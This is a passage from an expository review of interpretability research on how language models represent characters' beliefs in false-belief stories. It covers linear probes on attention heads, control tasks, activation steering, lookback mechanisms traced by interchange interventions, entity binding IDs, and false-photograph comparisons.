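Suppose a head produces only two numbers, −0.8 and 0.9, after the model reads the story in which Noor misses the swap and then the statement that the pitcher contains oat milk. The probes for Noor's belief and for the facts both use these numbers but weight them differently. If the belief probe has weights 0.5 and 3 and constant −0.2, its sum is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 3 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.1. The sigmoid of 2.1 is 0.89, so the probe classifies the statement as true for Noor. If the fact probe has weights 3 and 0.5 and constant 0, its sum is −1.95 and its probability is 0.12, so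 it classifies the same statement as false in fact.

### Why Noor's label is harder to read

The oracle label depends only on which milk the statement names. Noor's label depends on both that and whether she saw the swap. Neither fact alone helps predict her label, because half of the statements that name almond milk are true for Noor, and so are half of the statements that follow a story in which she sees the swap.

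This matters because a linear probe can only add up what it finds. Let s be +1 if the statement names the real contents and −1 if it doesn't, and let v be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. The statement is true for Noor exactly when s × v = +1. Now suppose that a head carries s and v along two separate directions and carries nothing else. A probe's score is then w₁s + w₂v + b, which should be positive when the statement is true for Noor and negative when it isn't:

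- When s and v are both +1, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. When both are −1, −w₁ − w₂ + b must be positive. Adding these gives 2b > 0.
- When only s is +1, w₁ − w₂ + b must be negative. When only v is +1, −w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative. Adding these gives 2b < 0.

No value of b satisfies both, so the probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. To do better, the probe needs activations in which the statement is already combined with what Noor saw.

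Many attention heads in Mistral-7B carried the facts, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy on the oracle label over 100 random splits of the data into training and validation sets. Most heads did no better than chance on the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% validation accuracy.

That figure is somewhat inflated, because with about a thousand heads, some will do well on any one validation set by luck. Over the 100 splits, the best head for the character's belief averaged 78.3%, and the ten best were all in the same layer. Zhu and colleagues found that these heads reliably exceeded 75%, even after a strict correction for testing several heads, so they do beat what a probe could get from the two separate facts, but only narrowly. Nonlinear probes scored higher, but they can multiply s and v themselves, so their scores don't show that the model does.

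BigToM states that Noor "sees" or "does not see" the swap, so a head could be detecting the word "not" without tracking anything about Noor. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the probing on ToMi, an older set of stories with a different format. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar, Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the reader has to work out that Evelyn missed the move. The heads that did well on one set of stories tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86, although the directions the probes found were only moderately similar. This makes it less likely that the heads were merely detecting "not".

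### Could the readout be an accident?

Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can find patterns in them by chance. With d numbers per example, a linear probe can almost always separate up to d + 1 examples by label, even if the labels are meaningless. The residual stream of Meta's Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers at each position, far more than a probe needs to fit a few hundred story labels. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the activations encode a character's belief, so researchers score probes on examples that were not used in training.

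Researchers can also check a probe with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on the same activations but with meaningless labels, and compare the scores. A probe is called selective if it does well on the real labels and badly on the meaningless ones. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) applied this idea, which they credit to Hewitt and Liang, to 12 models. When they randomly shuffled the labels for the character's belief, accuracy stayed at chance in every model. With the real labels, the probes were accurate for the Llama-2 models, but those for the Pythia models, which are smaller and less trained, did too poorly to count as selective.

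This control is not very demanding. If the test labels are random too, nothing can predict them, so even a probe that has memorized its whole training set will score at chance. Bortoletto and colleagues also ran a more informative check. They kept only the directions along which the activations vary most, from 2 to 1,000 of them, and retrained the probes. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy, even though they had far fewer weights with which to memorize.

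Neither check rules out that the model combines the two facts without using the result. Noor's label is a version of XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things holds. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, discusses why linear probes can read such combinations from language models even when the two features are unrelated. One explanation he considers is that the combinations become readable "by accident", or as a side effect of some other useful computation. An accidental combination would pass the tests above, because it is in the activations and also holds for new stories.

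A better control would combine two facts in the same way but choose them arbitrarily, such as whether the statement names the real contents and whether the story takes place in a café. If probes read that combination as easily as Noor's belief, their success would not show that the model treats the belief differently from any other combination. It can also help to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change, since an accidental combination need not affect the answers.

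### Model size, fine-tuning and wording

Bortoletto and colleagues also compared models, probing the residual stream instead of single heads. They tested six versions of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six versions of Pythia, with between 70 million and 12 billion. Probes for the facts did well in every model and reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia. Results for the character's belief varied much more between models, with probes reaching around 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is nearly the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues attributed this difference to training, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

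Within each family, beliefs could be read more accurately from larger models and from models fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. At each model's best layer, accuracy was higher for the chat version of Llama-2 than for the base version, by 20 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. Fine-tuning may help small models more because large ones already hold the information in readable form before fine-tuning. Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves of accuracy against model size, but the Llama-2 curves are based on only three models each, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

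In early layers, the probes' accuracy on the character's belief fell well below chance (50%). Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and found that Zhu and colleagues' code had raised every score below 50% to 50%. Scores reliably worse than chance mean that a probe has learned a pattern that reverses in the test stories, and a control with shuffled labels can't reveal such a pattern.

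To see how robust the information is, Bortoletto and colleagues changed the text in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement about the belief.
- They added an irrelevant statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed."
- They began the statement with "In the end", to make clear which moment it was about.
- They stated the character's initial belief in the story, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

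Stating the initial belief made the character's belief easier to read in the Llama-2 models. The other changes generally made it harder, including "In the end", which the researchers had expected to help. The irrelevant statement lowered accuracy in all the models. The drop does not seem to be simply because the statement comes last and the probe reads the last token, since probes for the facts read the same position and still scored about 95%. Information about the facts evidently survives the change, while the combination that gives the character's belief is more fragile. This resembles Ullman's finding that an extra space could change GPT-3.5's answer.

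### What happens when researchers push along the direction

To test whether the model uses what the probes read, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations while it was answering. They chose 16 informative heads and added a vector to each one's output:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction found by a probe, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. One of the directions came from a probe that sorted the texts into all four combinations of labels at once, and the push was towards the combination "true for the character, false in fact". The table shows how often Mistral-7B correctly said what a character believed after the push, given what the character had or hadn't seen. The last column counts stories for which it got both versions right.

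| Direction added | Character saw the event | Character missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| True for the character | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| True for the character, false in fact | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. But a statement can be true for the character and false in fact only if the character is mistaken, so pushing the activations in this direction for every story could favor answers that suit a mistaken character, even when the character is right. Such a bias could explain the fall from 95% to 85%, although Zhu and colleagues attribute part of it to replies that their scoring could not recognize as answers.

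The last column helps show whether the push made the model use the story better or only biased it towards one answer. A model that always named the original milk would never get both versions right. Mistral-7B got both right almost twice as often after the push, so its answers depended more on what the character had seen. The added vector was the same for every story, so it can't have supplied that information. The model must have had it already. Most likely, a strong bias towards the facts had kept the information from affecting the answer, and the push corrected that bias without giving the model any new ability to reason.

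In DeepSeek-7B, the other model they steered, the effect looks more like a simple change in bias. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character had missed the event and fell from 73% to 63% when the character had seen it. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. These figures imply that the model got only the false-belief version right in 10% of stories before steering and 36% after.

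The directions also improved accuracy on tasks other than the one they came from. When Zhu and colleagues reused them on questions about what a character would do, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% in false-belief stories and fell only from 92% to 90% in true-belief stories. Its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, and its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A direction that only favored certain phrases in BigToM would be unlikely to transfer like this, though a general bias towards earlier states of the world might.

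#### Steering without a probe

Bortoletto and colleagues got larger effects with a simpler method. They ran a model on each story twice, once followed by the right answer and once by the wrong one, subtracted the activations for the wrong answer from those for the right one, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the residual stream raised the share of stories that Llama-2-13B-chat got right in both versions from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for Zhu and colleagues' method. Adding the same average also raised the share from 31% to 87% on the harder questions that require inferring a belief from an action.

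Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, offer a reason why the simple average might do better. In three models, they compared the directions that best detected whether a text was true, or whether a review was positive, with those that best changed the model's behavior. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between averages. A probe avoids directions along which examples vary for other reasons, which helps it classify them but doesn't necessarily help change the model's answer. So the failure of "true for the character" in the table above doesn't show that Mistral-7B ignores the character's belief.

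Some of Bortoletto and colleagues' results need careful interpretation. Before steering, Llama-2-7B and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on both together, for all three kinds of question. A model that always answers with the same letter would produce this pattern if the right option has the same letter in both versions of a story. Several of these models rose to 54% on all of these scores after steering, which may mean only that they switched to the other letter. Switching letters can't explain the 91% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Bortoletto and colleagues also report that steering improved answers to control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant. But the scores for these stories are identical to the true-belief scores in all 12 models, before and after steering, so the control scores may not be a separate check.

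Steering can also change much else in the model. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used the averaging method on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and raised its accuracy on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still no better than guessing because each question has two options. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity then gave higher readings for perceiving emotions and lower ones for questioning. They conclude that the model succeeds because of emotional understanding, but the probe readings and accuracy could have changed together without one causing the other.

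### Models that watch a video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. It introduced GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, in which two colored triangles move between three rooms on a grid. In one scenario, the yellow triangle sees the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. The yellow triangle sees this move if it has left its door open, but if it has closed the door, it should still believe that the white one is in the red room.

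Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered all the questions correctly when the door was closed but only 6.2% of them when it was open. It nearly always treated the yellow triangle as mistaken, as GPT-3.5 did with the people in Ullman's altered stories. Mistral-7B made the opposite error with Noor. Twelve human participants got 99.9% right in both conditions.

Li and colleagues then probed the attention heads of two open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. They found many heads, from the middle layers to the last, that were sensitive to the distinction between correct and incorrect beliefs. But their training examples make the result hard to interpret. For a true belief, they compared right and wrong statements about the same video. For a false belief, the positive examples used a video showing only what the yellow triangle could see, while the negative examples used the full video. A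 probe could tell these apart by detecting which video the model had been given, without detecting what the triangle believes. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing the same story with both the right and the wrong statement.

Steering along the directions helped to some extent. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the share of video pairs with both answers right rose from 0.8% to 22%, still below the 25% expected from guessing both answers. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 60.4% with the door open and stayed at about 97% with it closed. Li and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL then got both answers right in 31.2% of pairs, but this is inconsistent with its accuracy in the two conditions. Accuracies of 60.4% and 97.4% would mean that it got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs.

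### Whose belief is the "oracle" label?

Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle label as the model's own belief, as do Bortoletto and colleagues. This is why Zhu's title includes the phrase "self and others". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same probes as detecting what an omniscient reader would know about the state of the world, and the experiments support this more modest description.

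Zhu and colleagues took the labels from the story, so the probes find whatever in the activations matches the story's facts. In Noor's case, almond milk is also the last milk poured into the pitcher, so the probe might only detect that the statement agrees with the latest description of the pitcher's contents. The 95% accuracy in the smallest Pythia suggests that a probe can read the label even from a weak model's activations. That model has about a hundredth of Mistral-7B's parameters and scored below chance on BigToM's questions.

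The label doesn't identify anything particular to the model, because any attentive reader of Noor's story would conclude that the pitcher contains almond milk. The model may believe this too, in the sense that it is what happens in the story, and there may be nothing to believe about a story beyond its facts. To separate the model's own beliefs from the story's facts, researchers would need texts that conflict with what the model has learned elsewhere, such as a story in which Paris is the capital of Italy, or one with a narrator who lies. If the probe trained on Noor's story classified "Paris is the capital of Italy" as true, it would be following the story. If it classified the statement as false, there would be a better case that it detects what the model itself takes to be true. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues ran this test.

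*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides some evidence that models handle what is true in a text much as they handle what a character believes. The researchers used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and replaced parts of the activations with those from a matching text. One set of directions carried the color both for questions about Anna's belief and for questions about reality, and changing it altered both answers about equally. Other directions, at the position where the model answers, determined whether it gave Anna's color or the real one. Steele and colleagues therefore treat reality as one of the perspectives a question can select, and take no position on whether any of these states is a belief.

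Zhu and colleagues describe Mistral-7B's mistakes as a failure to recognize that others may hold beliefs different from its own. Their results show only that the model's activations carried some information about what Noor had missed, while its answers mostly followed the facts of the story.

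## By what steps does a language model work out what a character believes?

Zhu and colleagues' probes could detect Noor's belief once the model had read her story, but a probe doesn't show how the model combined what was in the pitcher with what she had seen. Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) traced this computation word by word and layer by layer.

CausalToM is a set of stories that was written so that a model could answer questions about them reliably and one detail could be changed without spoiling the rest. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, because he filled it. Unless the story says that he can see what Carla does, he has no belief about what the cup contains, and the right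 answer is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models, and only three scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom. They ran most of their experiments on one of the three, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 92% with such sentences and 95% without.

### How models keep pairs together

To answer questions about Bob, a model must link the beer to Bob and the bottle, and the coffee to Carla and the cup. Researchers call this entity binding and had already studied it in texts that don't involve beliefs.

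Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model has to name the city where Bob lives. It can't do this just by registering which names and countries occur, because the text would contain the same words if Alice and Bob traded countries. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches a matching tag, or binding ID, to both members of a pair by simple addition:

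- activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + vector for tag 0
- activation at "France" = vector for France + vector for tag 0

"Bob" and "Thailand" get tag 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags and used it to swap the tags on the countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy on questions about Alice fell from 99% to 0%. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both returned accuracy to 97%, because the tags matched again. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 98%. The mechanism appeared in every large enough model of the two families they studied, although on one question-answering task the model bound the pairs in another way.

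Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags largely encode order. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, starting with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, activations at the box letters lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared. Shifting the activation at "Z" one step along this direction made the model answer that Box Z contains the stone. Two steps gave the map, and more steps gave later items, though the model sometimes repeated or skipped one.

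Dai and colleagues call this information an ordering ID. They argue that it tracks order rather than distance from the start of the text. Their argument uses filler such as "I will find out that", which moves every later word without changing which box comes first.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) suggests that such a mechanism can survive further training. The paper compared a model with versions fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics. All the models found the right item by tracking its position, mostly with the same components. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled the positional information better.

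### The lookback

Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses ordering IDs in a recurring pattern they call a lookback. It works like a coat-check ticket. One half stays with the coat, the guest keeps the other, and matching the halves later gets the coat back.

The model copies an ordering ID to two words in the text. The copy at the earlier word serves as an address and sits next to the payload, which is information the model may use later. The copy at the later word serves as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head at the later word retrieves the payload.

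The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. A head turns the vector r at the later word into a query, q = W_Q r, and the vector rₛ at each earlier word s into a key, kₛ = W_K rₛ. W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. The head's attention to word s is then proportional to

exp(q·kₛ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. Suppose the exponent is 5 for a word whose address matches the pointer and 0 for one whose address doesn't. Since e⁵ is about 148, the matching word gets over 99% of the attention shared between the two. The pointer and address don't have to be identical vectors, as long as the two matrices turn them into a query and key that fit together.

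This arrangement suits a language model because the story comes before the question, which could be about Bob or Carla. The model can store labeled information at certain words and retrieve the relevant part once the question arrives, instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

### From Bob's bottle to the word "beer"

The model gives "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" ordering IDs that mark them as the story's first character, first object and first drink. Carla, her cup and her coffee get IDs that mark them as the second of each. The model then copies the IDs of each character and object to the drink that goes with them.

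| Word in the story | Address stored at the word | Payload stored at the word |
|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first object | first drink |
| coffee | second character, second object | second drink |

When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model copies the IDs for Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". There the IDs form the pointer "first character, first object", which matches the address at "beer" and brings back the payload "first drink". This step, called the **binding lookback**, identifies the right drink but does not yet retrieve its name.

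The **answer lookback** retrieves the drink's name. The ID "first drink" now serves as the pointer and matches the same ID at "beer". This time the payload is the word "beer" itself.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", but the pseudocode that Prakash and colleagues published has no line for this case, so their account does not explain how the model produces that answer.

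### Swapping activations to test the steps

Prakash and colleagues wrote these steps as a short program and checked whether editing the network has the same effect as editing the program. They perform an interchange intervention on the network, using an original story and a matched one, and make the corresponding replacement in the program, which gives a predicted answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of story pairs in which the network gives this predicted answer:

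accuracy = (pairs where the edited network and the edited program agree) / (all pairs)

Each experiment used 80 pairs and repeated the replacement at every layer. A high score at a layer is evidence that the activations replaced there carry the information being tested.

The most telling experiment concerns the last token. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla then fills the cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee". In the matched story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with some other drink. The question is the same, and the answer is "tea". The researchers then copy the vector at the last token from the matched run into the original run. The result depends on what the vector holds:

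- If it already holds the answer, the model will now say "tea".
- If it holds the words "Carla" and "cup", the model will still say "coffee", because that is what they lead to in the original story.
- If it holds the ID "first drink", the model will say "beer", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 (of 80) made the model consistently output "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories. Copying it after layer 56 made the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. So the last token first carries a pointer to the answer and later the answer itself, and the answer lookback must happen between layers 52 and 56. Matching familiar phrases or storing the answer early would not easily explain the "beer" output.

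The result is also consistent with a program that has only one lookback. If the last token held "first character, first object" until layer 52 and used it to fetch the drink directly, copying it would also produce "beer". Evidence for a separate binding step must therefore come from edits at other words.

One of these edits targets the drinks. The matched story has the same two sentences in the opposite order, so beer is the first drink in one story and the second in the other. The researchers replaced the vector at each drink word with the vector at the same word from the other run. Since the words were identical, only information the model had attached to them could change the answer. The answer flipped from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38. This shows that by those layers the drink words carry IDs that determine which drink the model finds.

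To test whether the pointer and address come from one source, the researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and objects in the story. If the model copies these IDs to both the pointer and the address, both copies should change and still match, so the answer should stay the same. But if the researchers freeze the vectors at the drink words, the address will keep the old IDs while the pointer gets the new ones, and the model should fetch the wrong drink. Both predictions held, and with the drink words frozen, edits at layers 20 to 34 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Feng and Steinhardt used the same logic when they swapped tags on one member of each pair and then on both.

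#### Replacing only part of a vector

Copying a whole vector moves everything in it, so Prakash and colleagues also replaced only the part that seemed to carry the ID:

new vector = W × (matched vector) + (I − W) × (original vector)

W keeps only the part of the vector that lies along a small set of directions, and I − W keeps the rest. The researchers trained on 80 pairs to find directions that made the predicted answer more likely, and used another 80 pairs for validation. For the answer pointer and the answer itself, these smaller edits worked at the same layers as the full ones, which shows that a small part of the vector is enough. However, the whole-vector swaps are cleaner evidence for the steps themselves, because the directions were chosen to produce the predicted answer.

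### When one character watches the other

In some CausalToM stories, Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, so Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the **visibility lookback**. The model creates a "visibility ID" at the sentence about who sees whom, leaves one copy there as an address and passes another to the words of the question as a pointer. At those words, it then uses the pointer to fetch information that lets it take Carla's actions into account when working out Bob's belief.

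The test used pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could see the other's actions. The aim was to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink by copying activations from the story where the character could see into the story where the character could not.

| Words whose activations they replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about visibility | 10 to 23 |
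| The question and answer words | after 31 |
| Both | after 10, with no gap |

Replacing either set alone didn't work between layers 24 and 31. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model matches a pointer at the question to an address at the visibility sentences, so replacing only one leaves a mismatch.

This evidence is weaker than that for the other two lookbacks. A gap could also appear if the model copied the information forward over several layers, because neither place would hold all of it halfway through the copying. Replacing both sets of words would work under either explanation. No result here was like the "beer" result, where the proposed mechanism predicted an answer that other explanations would not.

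It is also unclear what the visibility lookback fetches. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it fetches the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let the model find that character's drink. In support, they found that the swap worked less well when they blocked the second visibility sentence from reading earlier parts of the text, especially when the block covered both the first visibility sentence and the sentence about what the watched character did. But with only two characters, "include what Carla did" and "include what the other person did" have the same effect. Stories with a third character would distinguish the two, but none of the three models could consistently answer such stories when they included visibility.

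### Other models and stories

The same swaps gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, again with 80 pairs per experiment. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the edits to parts of vectors. Qwen2.5-14B also used the binding and answer lookbacks for stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, as long as no character could see another.

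Prakash and colleagues also tested stories they hadn't written, using BigToM, the source of Noor's story. In the version they used, the answer is almond milk, the second milk in the pitcher. They copied the last token's vector from an unrelated story into Noor's story. The unrelated story's answer was "thrilling plot", the first of its two possibilities. They predicted that copying the vector at layers 33 to 51 of Llama-3-70B would change the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the first milk, and the network's answers matched this prediction. After layer 59, the copied vector produced "thrilling plot". The visibility experiments also followed the earlier pattern, with a gap between layers 17 and 26.

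The milk result is striking because oat milk did not appear in the story that supplied the vector. But it is weaker evidence than the "beer" result that the vector carried an ordering ID. The first milk mentioned in Noor's story is also the one that was there before the swap, and the one she would still believe was there if she had missed the swap. A vector that meant "the state before the change" would have had the same effect.

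Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment on less regular stories. They also found that the directions carrying the pointer differed greatly between BigToM and CausalToM, even though the pointer seemed to serve the same function in both. A tool that detected the pointer in one set of stories might therefore miss it in the other. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a more stable result for binding in general. The binding subspace kept its structure when the researchers shuffled the text or removed parts of it, and steering along the subspace still worked. But those changes alter the text less than switching to a different kind of story would.

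#### What CausalToM leaves out

The experiments used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so they can't explain its errors. The prompt also included the rules for belief, such as that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, so the model didn't have to supply the principle that seeing leads to believing. Nor did it have to infer who could observe whom from details like a closed door or a turned back, because the stories specified this.

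CausalToM's biggest gap is that none of its characters has a false belief. Each character fills a container once and nobody changes its contents, so the right answer is always either what the container really holds or "unknown". Bob may not know what the cup holds, but he can't have a false belief about it the way Sally does about her marble. Only the BigToM experiments involved false beliefs. The binding and answer lookbacks would also work for a question about what Bob put in the bottle, which doesn't mention belief. Similarly, Steele (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, reports that one format for storing and selecting information serves fictional and counterfactual contexts as well as beliefs.

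### Longer lists

With two characters, one is first and the other is last. This matters because Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models rely on order mainly at the two ends of a list. They tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples.

One of their shorter examples shows how they separated three ways of finding an answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the matched text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. The researchers copy the vector at the last token from the matched run into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model says next reveals what the vector carried:

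- A **positional** pointer to the second pair gives "jam".
- A **lexical** pointer, which carries the name in the question, leads to what Ann loves in the original text, "ale".
- A **reflexive** pointer leads directly to the word that was the answer in the matched text, "pie".

In lists of 20 items, the positional pointer controlled the answers at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of those in the middle, where it often led to a neighboring item. The models compensated by using the other two pointers.

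The models need the reflexive pointer because the vector at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" cannot contain anything about tea, which comes later. So if the question is who loves tea, the model can't find "Tim" by looking for a word labeled with tea. This problem doesn't arise in CausalToM, where the drink comes last in its sentence and the question is always about the drink.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three pointers in a formula for the score of item i:

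score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers select. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σₚ is greatest for items in the middle. Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w are fitted to the model's behavior, and w_lex and w_ref vary by item. The formula scored about 0.95 for similarity to one model's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical predictions. A formula with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from assuming that all 20 items were equally likely.

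Gur-Arieh and colleagues' findings are consistent with the "beer" result, since one would expect a positional pointer with two drinks. But they make it unlikely that a model could use ordering IDs alone to track who believes what in a long story with many characters. When the researchers added filler between the items, the positional pointer became less precise, and at 10,000 tokens of filler it carried almost no information about items in the first half of the list, except the first. They didn't study beliefs, so nobody yet knows how much a model relies on each of the three pointers in a long false-belief story.

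### Beliefs that the text states

A model sometimes has to work out a character's belief from what the character did and saw, but many texts state the belief directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue." Steele and colleagues compared the two cases. For the first, they used texts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When they changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what had almost no effect on the model's answer.

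Steele and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs don't need the visibility-dependent lookback, but models seem to end up representing both kinds of belief along largely the same directions. In models without instruction tuning, directions that controlled the answer for one kind of belief had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other. Carol's case also has the third character that CausalToM's visibility stories lacked, and the answers depended on which painter she saw. This fits the idea that the model fetches information about the particular character being watched, but Steele and colleagues changed only the text for this test and didn't locate that step in the activations.

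They did look inside the models to find out how a question selects Anna's belief or the real color. Their method resembles the experiment that produced "beer". They used a second text about someone's belief, with a different object and a different color. They took part of the vector at the end of that text and inserted it where the model was about to name the cup's real color. In every case, the model switched to the color Anna believed in, not the color from the second text. The inserted part therefore carried something like "answer from the character's belief" without carrying a color. Removing the directions that make up this part from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

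This selecting signal could be the same as a lookback's pointer. Finding out would require testing whether the signal controls where attention heads attend, which Steele and colleagues haven't done. A probe at the color word could already classify the color perfectly as belonging to a belief or to reality, even though the model selects between them only later, where it answers.

### Beliefs about beliefs

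A question about what Anna thinks Ben believes requires the model to consider two people's views rather than one. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) studied such questions, with up to four levels of belief, in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It hid individual paragraphs of a story from the model's attention and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's original answer.

When a model answered correctly, the paragraph that mattered most was the one containing the event that settled the full question. Hiding that paragraph made the correct answer at least 160,000 times less likely. Many wrong answers came from dropping the last person in the chain. For example, a model asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla believes would answer with what Anna thinks Ben believes. With four levels of belief, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's matched the answer to a shorter question of this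 kind. In these cases, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settled the shorter question. With two levels, the most common error was to give Ben's actual belief instead of what Anna thinks it is.

A model that retrieves evidence from a particular place in the story, and sometimes from the wrong one, would make errors like these, although the experiments didn't test for ordering IDs or pointers. Following the chain also seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the models only had to record who had which perspective on each event, and a separate program then worked through the question one person at a time, accuracy on questions that resist shortcuts rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen3.

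## Do models have mechanisms specific to minds, or general ones for tracking facts?

The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced could help a model answer any question about which things in a text belong together, not only questions about beliefs. A model may therefore work out Sally's belief using a mechanism that isn't specific to minds. Testing this requires a task as similar as possible to the false-belief task, except that the outdated information isn't anyone's belief.

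### The false photograph

Deborah Zaitchik published a study of such a task with preschool children in 1990. Suppose that Anne photographs the marble in the basket and then moves the marble to the box. To say where the marble is in the photograph, a child has to set aside where it is now, just as with Sally's belief, but doesn't have to reason about a mind.

Any outdated record can take the place of the photograph. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, use stories like these:

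- **Belief.** Tom drops his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia puts them in a desk drawer. Where will Tom look first?
- **Record.** A transit agency prints a bus schedule and later changes Route 9 to leave an hour later. The old schedules are still in circulation. Does Route 9 leave earlier or later on the printed schedule?

The right answers are "bowl" and "earlier". Suppose an experimenter disables a group of attention heads. If the model then answers "drawer" but still gets the schedule right, those heads seem to do something specific to reasoning about people. If it gets both wrong, they more likely help separate any outdated representation from the present facts.

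On its own, however, this pair of stories could mislead in two ways. First, the question about Tom is about what he will do, so it involves his wish to find the keys as well as his belief, while the question about the schedule involves no wish or action. Damage to predicting actions could then look like damage to attributing beliefs. Experimenters can avoid this by asking where Tom thinks the keys are. Second, the earlier state of affairs is the right answer in both stories, so a head that simply favored the earlier state would look like a general mechanism for tracking representations. Experimenters can check for this by adding stories in which Tom watches Mia or the agency reprints the schedule, so that the later state is the right answer.

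In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processes beliefs and photographs. Sahin used matched prompts that varied what a character believed, what was actually true, and which answer was correct. The main method was causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a particular component of the model.

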